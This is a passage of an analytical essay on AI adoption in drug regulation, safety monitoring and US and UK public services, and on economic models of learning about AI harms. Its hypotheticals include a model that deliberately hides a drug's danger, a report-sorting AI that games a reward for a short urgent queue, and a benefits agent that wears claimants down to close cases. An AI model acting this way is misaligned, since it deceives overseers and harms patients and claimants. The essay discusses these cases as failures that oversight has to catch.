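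The share of FDA staff using generative AI rose from 1% in early 2025 to more than 80% by May 2026, according to an FDA statement cited by IntuitionLabs. This resembles the late rush that the mask view predicts, though the 80% includes people who only use Elsa to tidy up their notes.

The Decoder relayed a CNN report from July 2025 in which FDA employees said that Elsa often invented studies or misrepresented research. Jeremy Walsh, then the agency's head of AI, acknowledged that Elsa could make things up. The FDA now says that human experts verify all of Elsa's inputs, analytic processes and uses of its output. If they do, the risk is modest, but thorough checking takes up much of the time that Elsa is supposed to save. Fakhouri told PharmaVoice that she doesn't believe the agency uses Elsa for final decisions, but she said it still isn't open enough about how it uses AI.

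Drug companies and FDA reviewers may come to rely on the same models. The FDA's AI, Elsa, originally ran on Anthropic's Claude and was moving to Google's Gemini in March 2026 (Chew and Yang, 2026, *FDA's Elsa AI Switches From Claude To Gemini*). Drug companies can buy both models. Turow suggests that companies run their submissions through AI before filing, which is good advice for any one company because the AI may find problems before the FDA does.

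A drug reviewer's use of AI could weaken the overall review if the company used the same model. Suppose a draft application contains 100 errors, and the company's AI finds 90. If the reviewer's AI also finds 90% of errors and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the company's AI, it will find about nine of the remaining ten. If both are the same model and tend to miss the same errors, it may find none. A reviewer working without AI might find more of those ten, even if she would have found fewer of the original 100. No public case shows this happening in a drug review. The agency could reduce the risk by using a different model or having people read some sections without AI.

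### Manufacturing

Regulators inspect drug factories against detailed rules known as good manufacturing practice. In the United States, a factory must fit any AI it uses into its existing quality system. If engineers retrain a model that checks drug vials, they should assess the effect of the change and may have to report it to the FDA.

The European Union has proposed more specific rules in Annex 22, a new part of its manufacturing guide. Under the draft, published in July 2025, manufacturers could use a model for critical work only if it is fixed after training and always gives the same output for the same input. The draft would exclude generative AI and models that continue learning in use. European Pharmaceutical Review notes that factories could still use language models for less critical work. For example, a language model could help draft a training manual but could not decide whether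 a batch is fit for sale.

According to *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026), one reason for the restriction is that language models don't suit the draft's tests. A factory has to prove that its test data were not among the training data, but it usually doesn't know what a commercial language model was trained on. It also has to show which inputs led to a decision, and a language model's explanation of its own answer may be invented afterwards. Finally, the draft relies on confidence scores to identify doubtful cases, but a language model's probabilities don't reliably measure whether its statements are true.

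The restriction may not last. EMA (2026) recorded about 1,300 comments on the draft. GMP Publishing's *Annex 22* reports that many opposed banning particular technologies and called for rules based on how critical the work is and how well people control it. It also reports that EMA arranged a workshop for 30 June and 1 July 2026 to reconsider the exclusion. In February EMA expected the final text by the end of the year, and in August IntuitionLabs' *EU GMP Annex 22* (2026) still described the annex as unadopted.

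A ban is clear for factories, but it prevents anyone from learning how language models behave in critical work. Risk-based rules would allow some of that learning, but they would also require inspectors who can tell a good safeguard from a poor one, and regulators would need time to train them.

### Side-effect reports

A company must keep watching for harm after its drug goes on sale. Doctors and patients send in reports, often as free text, and staff work out what happened, how serious it was and whether the drug may have caused it. AI can read and sort these reports much faster than people. BioSpace reports that medicines regulators in Brazil, Britain, Japan and Canada are also pursuing AI to monitor products already on sale.

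The FDA's seven steps apply to AI in safety monitoring, but with less outside scrutiny. Companies generally keep the documents on their monitoring procedures and show them to the FDA only on request, for instance during an inspection. A company may therefore complete all seven steps without discussing them with the agency first. It remains legally responsible for reporting side effects, whatever technology it uses. In Europe, EMA plans question-and-answer guidance on this use of AI.

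The lighter scrutiny is a weakness because errors here can affect people who already take the drug. It is also hard to know how common such AI is, since companies don't normally submit documentation for it, which makes submission counts a poor guide.

### Testing the drug and testing the AI

A drug company can adopt AI quickly even when its drugs reach patients slowly. An AI-designed drug may take ten years to reach patients because trials are slow, while the company has been using the AI since the week it bought it. The trials produce excellent evidence about the drug but very little about the AI's other work.

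Suppose a model designs a molecule for arthritis and wrongly predicts that it won't harm the liver. In a trial, 300 people take the drug and 300 take a placebo. After two months, blood tests show signs of liver damage in 24 people on the drug and three on the placebo, so the company stops the trial. The doctors don't need to know that AI designed the molecule, or why its prediction was wrong. The blood tests would reveal the damage even if the model were misaligned and had deliberately hidden the danger, because they don't depend on anything it reported. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this kind of outside control, which drug companies have used for decades.

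AI that analyses the trial, however, can draw a wrong conclusion from correct measurements of real patients. Suppose a drug does nothing for arthritis and makes some people sick. Of the 300 people on the drug, 60 drop out and 120 of the other 240 improve. In the placebo group nobody drops out, and 120 of 300 improve. If an AI writes analysis code that counts only people who finished, the success rates are 50% for the drug and 40% for the placebo. Counting everyone who started and treating the dropouts as not improved gives 40% for both. A statistician could catch this by rerunning the analysis from the original data, so it matters whether reviewers do that themselves or ask an AI that might make the same choice.

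Screening errors after approval are even harder to catch. Suppose the drug causes liver failure in one person in 10,000. If 3,000 people take it in trials, there is about a 74% chance that none of them gets liver failure (0.9999^3000). The regulator approves the drug, 500,000 people take it, and about 50 get liver failure. Doctors report 20 of these cases. Four reports use the words "liver failure", and the company's AI passes them to the safety team. The other 16 describe yellow skin and confusion, and the AI files them with 10,000 minor complaints.

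The safety team sees four cases among half a million patients, which could easily be a coincidence. The trials can't correct the mistake because they ended before the AI read its first report, so someone has to look at the reports the AI rejected. If staff read a random 500 of the roughly 10,000 rejected reports, they have about a 56% chance of finding at least one of the 16 cases among them (1 − 0.95^16). Searching all of them for symptoms of liver disease would work better, but only if someone already suspects that the drug harms the liver.

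The missing reports, like the split invoice, would not show whether the AI had made an error or was misaligned. If its developer had rewarded it for keeping the urgent queue short, teaching it about yellow skin would fix these 16 reports, but it would still tend to file other reports away.

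## How far public services have adopted AI

The commercial pressure that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to reward safety is weak in public services. Someone claiming a disability benefit can't apply elsewhere if the agency's AI treats them badly, whereas a bank's customers can leave. Public services rely more on auditors, courts and published records to expose failures. In the United States, for example, most federal agencies must publish a yearly list of the ways they use AI.

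### The federal inventories

These lists are the main evidence for Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), a think-tank report that also draws on job adverts and interviews with 11 current and former officials. The report found that reported uses of AI rose fivefold in two years.

| Year | Uses reported | Share from the five agencies with the most | Uses flagged as most consequential |
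|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 710 | 65.5% | No comparable figure |
| 2024 | About 2,130 | 51.7% | 351 (16.5%) |
| 2025 | About 3,610 | 52.5% | 445 (12.3%) |

These figures show growth of 69% between 2024 and 2025. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives 105% because it starts from a lower 2024 total of 1,757. Later additions seem to have raised that total to the 2,133 that ExecutiveGov reports.

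Some of the growth comes from fuller reporting. NASA listed 18 uses in 2024 and 425 in 2025, but its spokeswoman told FedScoop that actual use had not changed much (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*). NASA had started including research projects it previously left out. Without NASA, the government's total still grew by about 51%.

The totals also include projects that agencies have not yet launched or have abandoned. About 9% of the 2025 entries were retired, and nearly 60% of those with a known status were pilots or at an earlier stage. That leaves roughly three in ten, or about 1,100 uses, in regular operation.

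Large agencies account for most reported AI uses, and their share rose from 69% to 76% in a year. The 13 agencies with more than 15,000 employees listed an average of 211 uses each in 2025, compared with 48 at midsize agencies and five at small ones. Small agencies may have less need for AI, but Brookings suspects that some also lack the staff and money to experiment.

Many of the uses are for office work, but some affect people directly. Seventeen of the Social Security Administration's entries, about half its total, support benefits and other services. The Department of Justice listed 170 uses for law enforcement, and the Department of Veterans Affairs listed 166 for health care.

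### What an entry shows

If a federal agency bought the invoice agent, it would have to report it under *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. The entry would describe the problem the agent addresses, its outputs, its stage of development and its supplier. It would not have to include how many invoices the agent handles, how much money is involved or how often clerks reject its recommendations. None of the guidance's questions covers how much a system may do without a person's approval. If the agency later let the agent make payments, it might only have to change a few words in the description of the agent's outputs.

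The "high-impact" label is the closest thing to a measure of how much an AI use affects people. Under President Biden, agencies had to flag AI that controlled or significantly influenced outcomes affecting people's rights or safety. The Trump administration narrowed this to AI that is a principal basis for a decision. An agency might use AI to score disability claims from 1 to 100 and have an official make the final decision. It could then say that the official's judgement is the principal basis, even if she follows the score 99 times out of 100. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden rules, told FedScoop that it is much easier to tell whether AI is part of a decision at all.

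Agencies apply the high-impact label inconsistently. Two offices in the Department of Justice listed what appears to be the same tool, which predicts whether prisoners will reoffend, and only one called it high-impact. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories and found that 85% of those flagged in 2024 kept a high-impact label. Agencies downgraded 32, including some that help FBI field offices sort threats. They put 110 uses in a new category for AI that they had presumed was high-impact but then decided was not. The Small Business Administration's inspector general has asked for better classification of high-impact uses (Bracken, 2026, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*).

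An agency that runs a high-impact system must say whether it has tested the system, had it independently reviewed, set up monitoring and given people a way to appeal. More than 85% of the inventory entries for deployed high-impact systems lacked some of the required information. When an answer is blank, the safeguard may still exist, but outsiders can't check. Agencies had until early April 2026 to meet minimum standards for these systems or stop using them. Around that date, several agencies added details to their inventories, and some removed the high-impact label from systems. Removing the label might correct a mistake, but it also frees the agency from the standards.

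The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies are exempt from the inventories, which also leave out work by the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting body President Trump set up in 2025. Agencies can also report 20 common uses of commercial software collectively, including drafting documents, writing code and managing cyber security. For example, the US International Trade Commission's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) has one line for drafting with Microsoft's Copilot, with between 1 and 100 users. The inventories therefore give a reasonable idea of which agencies are starting AI projects, but little idea of how much harm those projects could do.

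### Why projects stall

Brookings blames the slow progress of many projects on staff shortages, caution, slow procurement, inflexible budgets and public distrust. Forethought also describes the first three. Only about 1,600 of the 56,000 technical jobs the government advertised after 2016 mentioned AI skills. Staff cuts in early 2025 may also have hit recent AI recruits hardest, because agencies can dismiss people more easily during probation. Officials who had successfully expanded a pilot said it helped to have a supervisor who explicitly allowed them to experiment.

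Few of these obstacles produce evidence about how AI behaves. Agencies begin planning a budget a year and a half before the financial year starts, so they must guess what AI will be able to do by then. A security authorisation does involve a real assessment, but it describes the system on one date, and a major change usually requires another. The Paperwork Reduction Act can even delay the collection of this evidence, because some surveys of the public need advance approval, and getting it can take six to nine months. An agency could wait that long to ask claimants whether its chatbot misled them, and the supplier may have replaced the model by then.

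Among AI projects not yet in full use, agencies build about as many themselves as they contract out, but outside contractors are involved in 72% of fully deployed projects. These figures cover only the roughly 1,600 entries that record who built the system. The difference may mean that agencies can build a prototype but need a supplier to run it at scale, or that newer projects rely more on in-house skills. If the first explanation is right, the officials who learned most from a pilot may not be the people running the final system.

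### Staff use AI faster than their employers

Civil servants can also use chatbots outside official projects. The polling company Gallup asks American workers about their use of AI. Makridis reports in *AI Adoption Rapidly Growing in Public Sector* that 43% of public employees used AI at work at least a few times a year in late 2025, up from 28% in mid-2024 and 17% in mid-2023. The figure for the private sector was 41%.

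Private-sector workers were still more likely to use AI frequently, meaning daily or several times a week (25% compared with 21%). The gap is small, but one might expect public employees to use AI more, because a larger share of them do office work, where AI is most useful. In finance, 40% of employees use AI frequently, nearly twice the public-sector figure.

Support from managers seems to increase AI use. In public organisations that have adopted AI, 65% of employees whose managers actively support it are frequent users, compared with 37% where support is low. Managers may also be keener on AI in jobs where it already works well, which could explain part of the gap. Only 37% of public employees said their organisation had a clear AI strategy, compared with 53% in the private sector.

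Some of this use is unapproved. A 2026 Thomson Reuters survey found that about 27% of government professionals use AI tools their organisation has not approved, compared with 34% of professionals across all industries. The true figures may be higher because people have a reason not to admit unapproved use. In Canada, KPMG's *Half of public servants turn to AI, raising risks* (2025) found that 22% of public organisations had adopted AI, while half of the public servants who used AI at work relied on publicly available tools. Employers may allow such tools, so this is weaker evidence of unapproved use. A survey of more than 1,000 civil servants in twelve American states, reported by the Hoover Institution, found that one in four used generative AI for work and that use was outpacing safeguards and training.

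Unapproved use can also be hard to trace. If a benefits officer copies a chatbot's faulty summary of a claimant's medical history into the file, the agency's records will show only that the officer wrote it. Banning the tool might reduce such use, but it would make staff less likely to report what went wrong.

### Access for millions

Governments can also give staff an approved chatbot, and in August 2025 the US government made this almost free. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for the whole government, announced a deal with OpenAI on 6 August that gave each agency ChatGPT for a year for $1. It announced a $1 deal with Anthropic on 12 August and a 47-cent deal with Google on 21 August. GSA says these deals reach about 3.5 million federal employees, according to Token Runner's *A Dollar a Year* (2026). Eric Ueland, a senior official at the Office of Management and Budget,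 told a conference in April 2026 that more than three-quarters of the main federal agencies had given at least 10,000 employees a major chatbot during 2025.

The low prices did not last. In September, Will (2026) reported in *OpenAI, GSA strike OneGov deal for ChatGPT through 2028* that OpenAI had agreed new terms that run through 2028 and charge by use. Anthropic also moved to charging by use in October, with a 40% discount (Wilkinson (2026), in *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*). Google extended its deal in November, after the 47-cent offer had expired (Will (2026), in *Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini*). Wilkinson describes agencies as having become dependent on promotional prices, a mild form of the reliance on suppliers that Forethought warns about. Charging by use could have a safety benefit, since a detailed bill would show which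 offices use AI most. But the research firm Gartner complains that suppliers don't explain clearly how they calculate the charges.

Access spread even faster in the Department of Defense. About 80,000 people there used generative AI when the second Trump administration began. The department launched a chatbot platform called GenAI.mil for office tasks in December 2025, and by July almost 1.7 million people had used it (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). That is more than half of the department's 3 million personnel. In September, a senior official said that about half a million people used it nearly every day (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). He still gave the total as 1.7 million, but another official claimed more than 2 million users in a single week (Graham, 2026, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users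 in one week*). The two figures conflict unless the officials counted users differently or the lower one was out of date.

Staff had also used the platform to create 100,000 agents by April. Two months earlier, officials had counted 378 AI uses across the whole department, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a report from GAO, Congress's audit office. Neither number is wrong, because an agent that formats a weekly memo is hardly comparable to a system that identifies military targets. But a department that tracks AI project by project could easily miss a risky agent among the 100,000.

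Chatbots have spread through public services with the speed of a late rush, but so far this has mostly meant wider access. Staff can draft emails with AI, while the process for deciding a benefits claim stays the same. In September the Pentagon's AI chief said the department was only now working out how to change the way it builds agents into its work. Moving from drafting with AI to deciding with it would be more dangerous, and it could also happen quickly because the accounts, contracts and habits are already in place.

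### What British auditors found

Britain's government also combines wide access to AI with limited change. *AI not widely used in government* (Horton, 2024) reported that in autumn 2023, 37% of 87 public bodies had deployed AI, usually for one or two purposes each, and 70% were piloting or planning it. The figures come from *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) by the National Audit Office, the UK's public spending watchdog, which also found that the 2021 national AI strategy had included no coherent plan for adoption in the public sector.

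A year later, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee examined the obstacles to adoption in its report *Use of AI in Government* (2025). An estimated 28% of central government's computer systems were obsolete, and about a third of the 72 riskiest had no funding for repairs, according to FutureScot's *Poor quality data and legacy IT systems present significant challenges*. The committee also found few examples of successful adoption at scale and no systematic way to share lessons from failed pilots, as Sanchez-Graells notes in *New UK report on Use of AI in Government contains exportable lessons*.

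If departments have no way to share lessons, ten of them could each try an AI that sorts letters from the public and separately discover that it puts letters mentioning suicide in the routine pile. Despite their caution, they would together have learned little more than a single department could have.

Public disclosure has been slow too. Central government must publish records of the algorithms it uses in decisions, but it had published only 33 by January 2025, according to Computer Weekly. In May 2026 the government told the committee that most deadlines for carrying out its recommendations had slipped to autumn or later, mainly for lack of resources (Beyond the Vote, *Letter from the Permanent Secretary*, 2026).

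The Compare the Cloud trade article *Every UK Government Department Now Uses AI* reports that all departments now use AI and 63% have a formal strategy, up from 35% in 2025. The National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) names Copilot as the main approved tool in central government. It warns that promised savings have not yet appeared, in government or in business, because saving a few minutes on many small tasks rarely frees a useful block of time. An applicant notices no difference if an official drafts a decision in ten minutes instead of thirty but the decision then waits three weeks for approval.

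The guide also warns that pilots can drift into live use without proper controls. For example, a team might test an AI on 50 benefit claims a week, with two people checking each result. As the backlog grows, the team gradually raises the number to 500 and checks only the unusual cases. The agency never assesses whether its evidence supports each increase. Nobody has formally approved a wider rollout, and the agency may still list the system as a pilot.

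### Robodebt and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Slow adoption helps only if public bodies act on signs of failure. Brookings mentions two automated systems, in Australia and the Netherlands, that did great harm. In both cases the rules were bad and institutions ignored warnings, but neither was a case of AI misalignment.

Australia's Robodebt scheme began as a pilot in 2015 and expanded to large-scale automated use in 2016. It looked for welfare overpayments by comparing the income people had reported each fortnight with yearly figures from the tax office. To make the two comparable, the software often spread the yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. For example, a student might earn A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose her job, claim benefits and correctly report no income. The software would divide her A$26,000 by 26 and calculate that she had earned A$1,000 in every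 fortnight on benefits. She would then have to disprove the resulting debt, sometimes with payslips from years before.

The Australian government unlawfully claimed more than A$1.7 billion from over 400,000 people and collected about A$750 million of it. Mothers later told a royal commission that the debts had contributed to their sons' suicides.

Officials had plenty of warning. Lawyers in the social services department advised in late 2014, before the scheme started, that this kind of averaging did not fit the law. Newspapers reported many complaints around the start of 2017. In March that year a tribunal member ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal. Because such rulings were unpublished and did not bind other cases, it could cancel one person's debt and keep using the method. It stopped relying on averaging alone in November 2019, shortly before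 it conceded in court that one woman's debt was unlawful. It promised refunds in May 2020, and the prime minister apologised in June.

The Dutch tax authority interpreted the 2005 childcare benefit rules to mean that a family could have to repay its whole benefit over a small failure. A parent who received €10,000 but couldn't prove that she had paid the last €200 of her own share might have to repay all €10,000. From about 2013 the authority pursued suspected fraud more aggressively, and it used a self-learning model to choose which applications officials should check. One of the model's inputs was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and the data protection regulator later found this use of citizenship unlawful and discriminatory.

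Officials estimated early on that about 26,000 parents were harmed, and the number grew as more came forward. Many had migrant backgrounds, and some owed tens of thousands of euros and lost their homes. Parents were contesting the decisions by 2014. In August 2017 the national ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families and recommended compensation, but the highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. A junior minister apologised to some of the parents that year. In January 2021, after a parliamentary inquiry, the cabinet took responsibility and resigned.

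Australia took more than two and a half years to abandon averaging after the tribunal's ruling, and the Dutch cabinet took almost three and a half years to accept responsibility after the ombudsman's report. Both cases are notorious, so they don't show how long public bodies usually take. The faults also brought in money, which made them look like successful action against fraud. If the software had overpaid 400,000 people, the finance ministry would probably have noticed within months.

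Still, the delay should worry anyone who expects a cautious public service to catch misaligned AI. The student in the Robodebt example could refute the software with a payslip and some arithmetic. Suppose instead that an AI agent, rewarded during training for closing cases, keeps requesting extra documents from the claimants least likely to appeal until they give up. Each request would look reasonable on its own, and a claimant who gave up could not know that the agent had treated her differently from other claimants.

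## Whether harm is learned by waiting or by using

An AI agent that wears down benefit claimants harms nobody until an agency uses it. But if the fault shows only in real cases, the agency can't discover it by waiting. Economists have formally modeled the choice between waiting and adopting, and two of their models lead to nearly opposite recommendations because they are based on different assumptions about how people learn of harm.

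### Learning by waiting

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) model an economy in which each sector can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to be harmful. If it does, a disaster eventually happens, and the sectors using the technology start to suffer damage. Some can switch back at once, but the rest suffer the damage permanently. Acemoglu and Lensman mostly have misuse in mind, such as disinformation and cyberattacks, though the same mathematics could describe misalignment.

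Nobody knows at the start whether a disaster is coming. If it is, its timing doesn't depend on how many sectors use the technology, so each year without one is mild evidence of safety. A planner who wants the best result for society lets the least dangerous sectors adopt first and adds more dangerous ones as confidence grows.

Let O and N be a sector's yearly output with the old and new technology, growing at rates g_O and g_N, and let r be the rate at which the planner discounts the future. Damage is δ times N. The current probability that a disaster is coming is μ, its yearly rate of arrival if it is coming is λ, and the chance that a sector can't switch back is η. If all sectors gain equally from the new technology, a sector should adopt it when

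N − O > μλη × [O/(r − g_O) + (δ − 1)N/(r − g_N)]

The left side is the extra output this year. The right side is the chance that a disaster happens this year and the sector is stuck with the new technology, multiplied by the resulting loss. That loss is all the future output of the old technology, plus the amount by which all future damage exceeds the new technology's output. If every sector could switch back (η = 0), the right side would be zero, and each should adopt the new technology as soon as it was better.

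In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and it would take an average of 20 years to arrive. Half the sectors would be stuck, with damage of one to five times their output. The old technology grows at 2% a year and the discount rate is 4%. With these numbers, the rule gives the following path for two growth rates of the new technology.

| Years without a disaster | Chance that one is still coming | Sectors that should have adopted (2.6% growth) | Sectors that should have adopted (3.8% growth) |
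|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 13% | 0% | Under 1% |
| 20 | 8% | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 5% | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 3% | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 2% | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 1% | 100% | 100% |

Adoption is convex, meaning it starts slowly and then speeds up. This is because each halving of the probability of disaster roughly doubles the damage the planner is willing to risk, even when the probability is already small. This pattern also requires sectors to differ mainly in how much damage they could suffer. If they differ in how much they gain, adoption can slow down over time, according to an appendix in the working-paper version, *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023).

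The faster-growing technology starts to spread sooner but takes longer to reach every sector. In the model, damage grows with the technology's capability and never ends for a stuck sector. Damage that starts at £1 a year has a present value of about £71 (1/0.014) at 2.6% growth and £500 (1/0.002) at 3.8% growth. Most of the benefits also lie far in the future, so a few years' delay loses only a small part of them.

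This result holds only if the damage is large and grows with capability. If the damage is a fixed amount, faster growth is a reason to adopt faster, as Acemoglu and Lensman show in another appendix. A bank that caps what its agent can pay out each day is closer to the fixed-damage case.

Firms left to themselves adopt too early, because part of the damage falls on other people. A tax on using the technology would slow them down, but charging every sector the same rate is generally not enough. Suppose a disaster would cost society £5 for every £1 of a social media company's output, but cost the company only £1. For a parcel company, both figures are £3. Under any uniform tax, the social media company adopts first because its own losses would be smaller, though society would prefer it to adopt last.

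Taxing each sector at its own rate could correct the order in which sectors adopt the technology, but the regulator would need to know a lot about the damage in each one. Acemoglu and Lensman also consider barring the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date, while leaving the others free to use it. They prove that some such ban is always better than no regulation, as long as firms bear only part of the damage.

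### Learning by use

Gans (2024) instead assumes, in the main model of *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, that people discover harm only through real use and that wider use is more likely to expose it. He calls the alternative "lab learning" and notes that it is common for drugs and building materials but harder when a technology changes how people behave. For example, a bank can test an agent on old invoices, but fraudsters adapt to the agent only once it pays real ones.

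Gans's model has two periods. Suppose a regulator must decide how many banks may let agents pay invoices. If all of them do, they gain £100 million in each period. There is a 30% chance that the agents have a serious flaw, which would cause £400 million of harm in each period. Both amounts shrink in proportion if fewer banks take part. One period of full adoption loses £20 million on average (100 − 0.3 × 400), so a regulator who could learn nothing more about the flaw should not let any bank use the agents.

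Now suppose the regulator can learn by waiting, because researchers have a 50% chance of finding a flaw if one exists during the first period, however many banks use the agents. The regulator should allow no use in that period, since use would lose money and provide no extra information. If the researchers find nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to about 18%, and all the banks should adopt the agents. This plan gains £25 million on average, including cases where the researchers find a flaw and the regulator keeps the ban.

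Suppose instead that only using the agents can reveal a flaw, and that the chance of revealing it equals the share of banks using them. If every bank adopts immediately, the banks lose £20 million on average in the first period, but any flaw is certain to show. There is a 70% chance that the agents have no flaw, in which case the banks gain £100 million in the second period. If a flaw shows, they stop using the agents. The average total gain is £50 million, so the regulator should let every bank adopt at once. This is the opposite of the earlier advice, although the benefits, harm and prior probability are the same.

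The advice also depends on how many banks take part. If a share x of them adopts in the first period, they lose 20x on average (in millions of pounds). Moving to full adoption after a quiet first period is worth 90x − 20, where 90 is the average loss avoided by exposing a flaw, or 0.3 × (400 − 100). The total, 70x − 20, is positive when x is above about 29%. A ban is better below that share, and the benefit of adoption keeps growing above it as more banks take part. A pilot at 5% of banks would be wasted, because a quiet period would only lower the chance of a flaw from 30% to 29%, and adoption doesn't break even until that chance falls to 25%.

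Let b be the benefit, d the harm and β the weight on the second period. Full early adoption beats a ban when μ < (1 + β)b/(d + βb), a cutoff of 40% in the example. If nobody can learn, the cutoff is b/d, or 25%. These cutoffs are derived from Gans's payoff formulas because some of the cutoffs printed in his January 2024 draft contain errors.

### When banks can't go back

If the bank had dismissed the clerks who used to pay invoices and scrapped their software, it would have to keep using the agent even if a flaw appeared. Gans treats full reversibility and full irreversibility as separate cases. The table applies both to the example, and also covers a 20% initial chance of a flaw, at which full adoption would be worthwhile on average even without learning.

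| Initial chance of a flaw | Can banks switch back? | Banks that should adopt first if use teaches | Banks that should adopt first if time teaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Yes | All | None |
| 30% | No | None | None |
| 20% | Yes | All | All |
| 20% | No | Two-thirds | None |

If the chance of a flaw is 30%, a rollout large enough for the regulator to learn from would leave too many banks stuck with any flaw. Even the best partial rollout, at 39% of banks, loses about £6 million on average. But early use can still be worthwhile when adoption is irreversible. If the chance of a flaw were 27%, the regulator should let 45% of banks adopt, while a regulator who couldn't learn from the rollout should allow none.

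Banks can make adoption easier to reverse by keeping some clerks in practice and the old software running, though both cost money. They can also reduce the harm directly, for example by capping payments. If caps halved the harm to £200 million, full adoption would be the best choice in all four rows of the table, whichever way people learn. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on outside controls, provided the controls work against the agents in question.

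In the commentary *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans recommends small-scale experiments that reveal harm while people can still limit the damage. That advice doesn't follow from the example, in which a 5% pilot was useless. It requires small trials to provide more than a proportional share of the information about harm.

In Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles's model (*Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), the first few users of a new system reveal a great deal about it, and a large enough sample makes learning certain. If 5% of banks were enough to expose any flaw in the invoice agents, the best plan would be a trial of exactly that size. It would lose £1 million on average in the first period and gain £70 million in the second. That is better than either waiting or adopting everywhere, but this result assumes that rare failures would show up among so few banks.

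Regulators can also learn different things from waiting and from use. An annual audit might expose wrong payments that no amount of use in January would reveal, but auditors have nothing to examine if no bank used the agent. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model both kinds of learning together, assuming that firms can't reverse adoption and may underrate the harm to others. They find that the regulator gets the best worst-case result by limiting how much use can grow in each period and adjusting the limit as evidence arrives. For example, a regulator might plan to let 5% of banks use the agents this year and 20% next year, but cancel the increase if the audits find serious problems.

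### Who bears the harm and who learns

Unlike a single planner, real banks don't count all the harm or use everything that anyone learns. Suppose there are 100 equal banks, they learn about harm by using AI, and they can switch back. A bank that bears its own harm loses £200,000 on average by joining an early rollout. If the rollout is already large enough to inform the regulator, the bank's participation adds knowledge worth £900,000 to the whole sector but only £9,000 to the bank itself. The bank would therefore rather let the others go first. Gans expects a similar problem between countries.

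If customers bear the harm instead, the bank expects to gain £1 million, so it adopts immediately and has no financial reason to stop when a flaw appears. Whether banks adopt too slowly or too quickly therefore depends partly on who bears the harm, which differs between a wrong payment to a supplier and an unfair refusal of a loan.

Making developers pay for the harm they cause doesn't fully solve this. Guerreiro and colleagues assume developers are more optimistic than society and so underestimate what they will owe. A regulator could correct for this with a higher tax if it knew what each developer believed, but developers have an incentive to exaggerate their pessimism to get a lower tax. Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator either allow release or require a limited trial, then use the results to approve or withdraw the system. Finance already has something similar in regulatory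 sandboxes, where firms test products on a limited number of customers. Britain's FCA introduced them in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have adopted the approach.

Learning across sectors is harder to arrange. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, as time passes, every sector learns at the same rate. In practice, a hospital may learn very little about an AI that sorts side-effect reports from years of AI handling invoice payments. But where the lessons do transfer, one sector has a reason to wait while another uses AI.

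Suppose the hospitals face the same numbers as the banks, can switch back, and could expose any flaw through their own use. They should wait for the banks only if the banks' experience has at least a 78% chance of exposing a flaw that matters to hospitals. If hospitals couldn't switch back, a chance of just over 22% would be enough. So late adopters can most easily justify relying on others' experience when their own mistakes would be permanent.

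### When the technology changes

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, the new technology improves every year, but whether it is harmful is fixed from the start. Old evidence about harm therefore stays valid, whereas evidence about an AI system can become outdated when the supplier replaces its model.

Suppose the supplier replaces the invoice agent between the two periods. There is a 50% chance that the new agent has the same status as the old one, whether sound or flawed. Otherwise, it has a 30% chance of being flawed, regardless of the old agent's status. If people learn about harm by using the agent and banks can switch back, the replacement reduces the value of full early adoption from £50 million to £8 million. If they learn about it by waiting, the value of waiting falls from £25 million to £4 million. In both cases, the regulator should keep the ban if the chance that lessons from the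 old agent apply to the new one is below about 40%. Waiting is worth more only if researchers spend the time studying the agent that banks will use.

Knowledge about the organisation stays useful longer than knowledge about a particular model. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) compares a firm that deploys AI fully, one that runs a pilot and one that waits, while the available models improve. The firm's earnings depend on its capability multiplied by the quality of the model, so what it learns from a pilot becomes more valuable as models get better. A pilot beats waiting only if this gain exceeds the pilot's cost.

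Tewari also finds that a firm can do better by delaying full deployment when it expects faster progress, particularly if a system installed today would benefit little from later improvements. Tewari works at a venture capital firm, and the paper is about a firm's profit rather than harm to other people. Still, a bank could use it to justify practising with an agent now and waiting to let it make payments.

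### What the three views can claim

People who think slow adoption protects can cite Acemoglu and Lensman for delaying dangerous and irreversible uses while evidence accumulates, but the model doesn't justify the delays that banks and agencies actually have. The planner in the model delays adoption in a sector because of the damage the sector could suffer, not because it has no use for AI or can't connect it to old software. The 40 or 60 years in the numerical example also depend on rough guesses about the chance and size of a disaster, and Acemoglu and Lensman stress how uncertain these values are.

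Gans's model partly supports the view that slow adoption hides misalignment. If harm shows up only in use, an agency that stays out learns nothing, and its clean record shouldn't raise confidence. But the case for early adoption requires somebody to notice the harm and stop it. The Australian government had legal advice and a tribunal ruling against Robodebt's method and carried on. In an agency that ignores such warnings, faster adoption would add harm without the benefit of learning.

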